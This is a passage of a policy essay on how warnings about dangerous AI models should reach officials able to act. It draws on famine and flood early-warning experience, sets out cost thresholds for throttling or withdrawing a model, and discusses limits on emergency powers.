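Part of the obstacle was legal. Al Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, controlled the famine areas. American sanctions made it a crime to make financial transactions with the group, and under a separate statute aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached it. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States gave less. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, left the region in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports of stolen aid, and al Shabaab then banned it. The United States partly relaxed its restrictions only after the UN declared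 famine.

Dallaire lacked permission to act, whereas aid agencies in Somalia feared prosecution under US counterterrorism laws. Médecins Sans Frontières and the Red Cross still kept working in al Shabaab's territory, so the law was not an absolute barrier. Seal and Bailey conclude that an aid agency needs five things before responding to a famine warning: staff or partners in the area, access to the people at risk, money, operational capacity and legal protection. Agencies in Somalia had serious problems with all five.

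Officials in donor governments also had personal reasons to wait. They shared the blame for paying late with every other donor, but if they paid early and no famine came, anyone could trace the wasted money to them. One aid worker told Bailey that agencies were asking these officials "to put their jobs on the line".

### Fitting the warning to the recipient

A warning should go first to someone who can act on it. In the aid agencies that Bailey studied, local staff watched the forecasts while headquarters decided what to do. A worried employee would often send an email and feel the job was done, while the message sat among a hundred others. Each extra person in the chain adds delay and can assume the next one will act. Bailey wanted country directors to be able to respond on their own, up to a set overspend. Under California's SB 53, a report of the pathogen flaw could go to an office that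 can only pass it on, so the law should at least specify who must receive it next. If no office has the necessary power, a copy should also go to whoever can grant that power, with a request to do so.

The evidence must also fit the recipient's decision. In February 2011 FEWS NET warned that poor spring rains could cause a severe crisis. A donor told Bailey that this was "not useful to unlock resources", because donors responded to deaths and malnutrition rather than rainfall. AI laws have their own tests, such as the European Commission's "serious and substantiated concern" or the past incident that the AI Kill Switch Act would require. A report that a jailbreak succeeds in 60% of attempts satisfies neither test. The Commission would also want a biologist's judgement of how much the model's answers help and an estimate of how many Europeans can use it. But the sender should not wait for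 all of this. OpenAI delayed telling Australia because it wanted more of the facts first.

Each level of alarm should have its own measures. When WHO issued its highest alert in January 2020, every government had to work out what the alert required of it. *From Alert to Action*, by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, recommends that laws set out who does what and which conditions release money before a disaster. For AI, a low alarm could give government testers access to the model and require the developer to preserve its records. A middle level could restrict the dangerous capability, and only the highest would take the model offline. The Kill Switch Act lists similar steps but does not tie them to levels of danger.

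The organization that issues a warning should not also have to pay for the response or carry it out, because that gives it a reason to play down the danger. As the forecasts for Somalia got worse, the aid agencies kept their funding appeal at about the same level because they thought a larger one was politically unrealistic. The forecasters, who did not have to run the relief effort, kept warning. At OpenAI, the people who decided that the June alert was no reason to stop worked for the company running the test. An outside monitor would have had less at stake but would also have seen less, so independence is useful only with access to the developer's records. A competitor like Amazon is independent in one sense, but it gains if the government overreacts.

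The recipient of a warning should have to act on it or explain why not. Others can then see when the recipient has failed to respond, and a written reply also shows who made the decision. Some aid agencies kept so few records that nobody could later tell whether anyone had decided not to respond or had never considered responding. The EU's AI Act would be stronger if it required the Commission to answer the scientific panel's alerts by a fixed date.

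Finally, the people involved should practise responding to warnings. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for particular scenarios. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans, and would update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to follow their plans. Someone must also be responsible for fixing the problems that drills reveal. Britain's financial exercises revealed the gap in its bank law, but nobody closed it in time.

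### How likely the harm must be

A recipient also needs to know how sure it must be before it acts. A simple test compares the expected benefit of a measure with its cost. If *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *a* the share of that loss the measure would avert and *C* the cost of the measure, then acting pays when

$$p \times L \times a > C$$

Suppose that the harm from a dangerous model would be 100 units, an invented figure. Throttling the model, which means limiting how much people can use it, costs 2 units and averts 80% of the loss. It pays when

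$$p > \frac{2}{100 \times 0.80} = 2.5\%$$

Withdrawing the model costs 10 units and averts 95%. Compared with doing nothing, it pays above about 10.5%. But a recipient that can throttle should withdraw the model only if the extra protection is worth the extra 8 units:

$$p > \frac{10 - 2}{100 \times (0.95 - 0.80)} \approx 53\%$$

Now suppose that the recipient has too few engineers to throttle the model properly, and users easily get round the limits. If throttling averts only 10% of the loss, it does not pay until the probability reaches

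$$\frac{2}{100 \times 0.10} = 20\%$$

By then, withdrawal is the better choice. The table compares the best decisions for recipients that can throttle well and for those that cannot.

| Probability of harm | Throttling averts 80% | Throttling averts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 2.5% to 10.5% | Throttle | Do nothing |
| 10.5% to 53% | Throttle | Withdraw |
| Above 53% | Withdraw | Withdraw |

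The weaker recipient therefore waits longer and then acts more drastically. The Commerce Department's order in June partly fit this pattern, because export law gave the department no milder remedy to impose while Anthropic repaired Fable 5.

A legal mandate that allows action only after an incident rules out throttling before one, when it is useful and causes little disruption.

Bailey made a similar comparison with real estimates from a study for the British government. In the Wajir district of Kenya, early action against a drought cost $85 million and a late emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it saves money whenever the chance of a crisis is higher than

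$$\frac{85}{257} \approx 33\% \text{ in Wajir} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{209}{1{,}614} \approx 13\% \text{ in southern Ethiopia}$$

Donors could act needlessly about twice for every real crisis in Wajir, and six times in southern Ethiopia, without spending more than if they had waited. Counting the lives saved would justify acting at even lower probabilities.

Nobody has comparable figures for AI. If the loss is large enough, as with human extinction, the formula will justify almost any measure even at a tiny probability. The harm from a false alarm is also easy to underestimate, because it includes the chance that people will ignore the next alarm.

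### Money released by a trigger

Triggers let officials settle these questions before a forecast arrives. The UN tried this in Bangladesh in July 2020, with money from its Central Emergency Response Fund. The plan had two triggers, both based on one river gauge:

- a readiness trigger, when forecasters saw a more than 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood about ten days ahead;
- an activation trigger, when the forecast for five days ahead put the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

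The readiness trigger came on 4 July, and WFP started phoning households to check their details. After the activation trigger on 11 July, it sent cash to 23,434 households by mobile phone, in most cases before the river peaked. In the previous year's flood, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared these households with similar ones that got nothing. Three months later, children in the households with cash were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. Families with cash had also been more likely to move people and animals out of the flood's way. However, the cash was not assigned at random. The households without it missed out because they lacked an active account with the one payment company WFP used, and they may have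 differed in other ways.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that gives a better idea of the effect of speed alone. The trial assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash either around the time of a flood or at least a month later. Soon after the flood, families who already had the money scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and felt somewhat better. Once everyone had been paid, the two groups did equally well. Early payment therefore spared families some hardship and left them no worse off later, but the gains were modest. The trial did not test the effects of false alarms or misdirected help, because the researchers chose the recipients beforehand and the floods came.

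Somalia has had more trouble with triggers. In June 2020 a pilot released $15 million when forecasts of hunger reached an agreed level. The trigger did not measure the cause of the hunger. Planners had designed the response for drought, but this hunger came from COVID-19, locusts and floods. Gettliffe (2021), in *UN OCHA Anticipatory Action*, found that staff were unsure how to apply a plan written for a different disaster and had little room to change it.

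The next drought met the thresholds in February 2021, and the fund allocated $20 million in April, according to PreventionWeb. The allocation took about two months even though the conditions had been agreed in advance. The fund (CERF) says the money was meant for 661,166 people.

It was also very little compared with what the country eventually needed. In 2022 Somalia's humanitarian funding passed $2.3 billion, more than 100 times the trigger payment. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee's independent *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia* (2025) found that forecasts were good and shared funds paid out early, but most of the extra money again took too long to arrive. The aid still helped prevent a famine. The drought killed an estimated 74,700 people in 2022 and 2023, and the evaluators thought the toll would have been at least tens of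 thousands higher without aid.

A trigger also cannot release money that donors have not provided. When UN agencies warned in May 2026 that Somalia could face another famine, the country's aid plan had only 15.2% of its funding (Donmez, 2026, *UN agencies warn Somalia at risk of renewed famine as hunger crisis*). By September, WFP expected to reach fewer than 5% of Somalis facing emergency hunger from October (Xinhua, 2026, *WFP warns of critical funding shortfalls as climate risks surge in Somalia*).

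AI has no equivalent of a river gauge, and even some flood schemes fail for lack of data. A pilot in South Sudan could not find forecasts accurate enough for a formal plan (Anticipation Hub's *Early warning systems in fragile, conflict-affected and violent contexts*). The two-step design may still be worth copying. A credible report of the pathogen flaw could start preparations that cost little, such as opening the model to government testers and finding out which companies host it. If the testers reproduced the flaw, an order restricting the model could follow without further debate.

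### When recipients lose their options

A government that can respond to a warning this year may be unable to respond to the same warning next year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. It starts from a plan in which governments ban training above a set amount of computing and gather AI chips into data centres that other countries can monitor. It then sorts the developments that would make this plan unworkable into four groups.

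| Group | Example | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread to too many places to track | With difficulty |
| Training limits | Better methods produce dangerous models with far less computing | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone publishes or steals the weights | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Major powers refuse inspections | Yes |

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. That makes training much easier to control than use. Better methods keep reducing the computing that a given level of ability requires, by somewhere between 3 and 60 times a year according to the estimates Barnett cites. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would, after two years, need

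$$\frac{100{,}000}{3^2} \approx 11{,}000 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{100{,}000}{60^2} \approx 28$$

Inspectors could find a data centre with 11,000 chips, but probably not a room with 28. With estimates this far apart, nobody can say how long the plan would remain workable. Barnett finds no clear points of no return in any of the four groups and therefore advises governments to act early. He wants them to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring and require developers to report what their models can do.

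Barnett, who also co-wrote the 2025 proposal for an AI "Off Switch", accepts that his analysis matters less to governments content with less safety. Advice to act early without a threshold could also justify almost any restriction. Most of the steps he proposes taking now would mainly gather information, but limiting chip sales to small buyers would burden those buyers.

His basic point applies to much less ambitious plans. Lead time can run out before any harm occurs, when the recipient loses the means to prevent it. If the developer of the model with the pathogen flaw publishes the weights on Tuesday, a shutdown order on Wednesday will achieve little, even if nobody misuses the model for a year.

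Recipients can also lose options for ordinary political reasons. CISA, the agency that would enforce the Kill Switch Act, has lost staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute temporarily lost access to new American models. A warning system should therefore monitor its recipients as well as the danger. Every few months, someone should check whether each recipient still has its legal powers, its testers and its access to models, and whether the models it may have to restrict are still on servers it can reach. If any of these has been lost, the system should issue a separate warning about the loss.

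### Limits on emergency powers

A government can also abuse powers it holds in advance. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to the American states during COVID-19. Governors had already used their emergency powers by the time Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

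Cato wants states to set the rules for an AI emergency in advance. To declare one, a governor would need objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would have an end date, and it would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. The law would list the permitted measures and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

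Under Cato's proposal, the vote within 14 days would not slow the first response, but the independent finding might, because a company's internal warning would not be enough by itself. If testers needed a week and the danger were two days away, the government could not act in time. As a compromise, the cost test suggests letting officials order a cheap, reversible measure for a few days on the developer's warning alone, but requiring an independent finding before they withdraw a model. The June order against Anthropic's models had no published findings, no end date and no vote in Congress.

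### Whether resilience would work better

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should put most of their effort into making society more resilient. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies rather than the people who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for them.

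Narayanan and Kapoor's practical argument is that control over AI will not last. Nuclear non-proliferation was very expensive, and it worked partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no such bottleneck in AI and think rivals can match the leading models within months. If restrictions delay rivals by only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen their defences.

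Barnett does see a bottleneck in the few companies that can make advanced chips. The disagreement is partly about what governments would be trying to control. Controls on chips matter most for limiting the training of the next model, and they help little once a dangerous model is small enough to run almost anywhere. The two sides are close on the problem of containing such a model, since Barnett also thinks governments could hardly contain a dangerous model after its release.

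The cost test supports the case for resilience. If better defences cut the loss in the earlier example from 100 to 50, throttling is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 5%. Withdrawal is never better than throttling, even if the harm is certain, because its extra protection is worth at most 7.5 units and costs 8. But resilience helps only where defences exist. A hospital can repair its software in days, while protecting a population from a new pathogen could take years.

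Resilience also depends on warnings. Services Australia could fix its portal only after someone told it about the flaw. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own criteria, a shutdown law with published conditions would be less extraordinary than the June order, because elected lawmakers would have debated it first.

### Disputed thresholds and missing mandates

Experts disagree so widely about AI that they may never agree on what level of danger should trigger a response. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate disaster. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to avoid the disaster. He thinks AI companies and governments are in a similar position, and his registry would let them see each other's plans without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is.

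People can also agree on a measure while disagreeing about the risk. In the earlier example, someone who puts the probability at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% should both choose to throttle the model. Two people should choose different measures only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 2.5% or 53%. This is a good reason to give recipients several measures of different strength rather than only the power to shut the model down.

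A warning can be worth sending to an office without powers, because it may persuade lawmakers to provide them. Luxembourg's parliament let the authorities cap mortgages after the European Systemic Risk Board's warning, though the first limits took more than four years. That delay may be acceptable in a housing boom, but it is too long when an AI model already on sale has a flaw.
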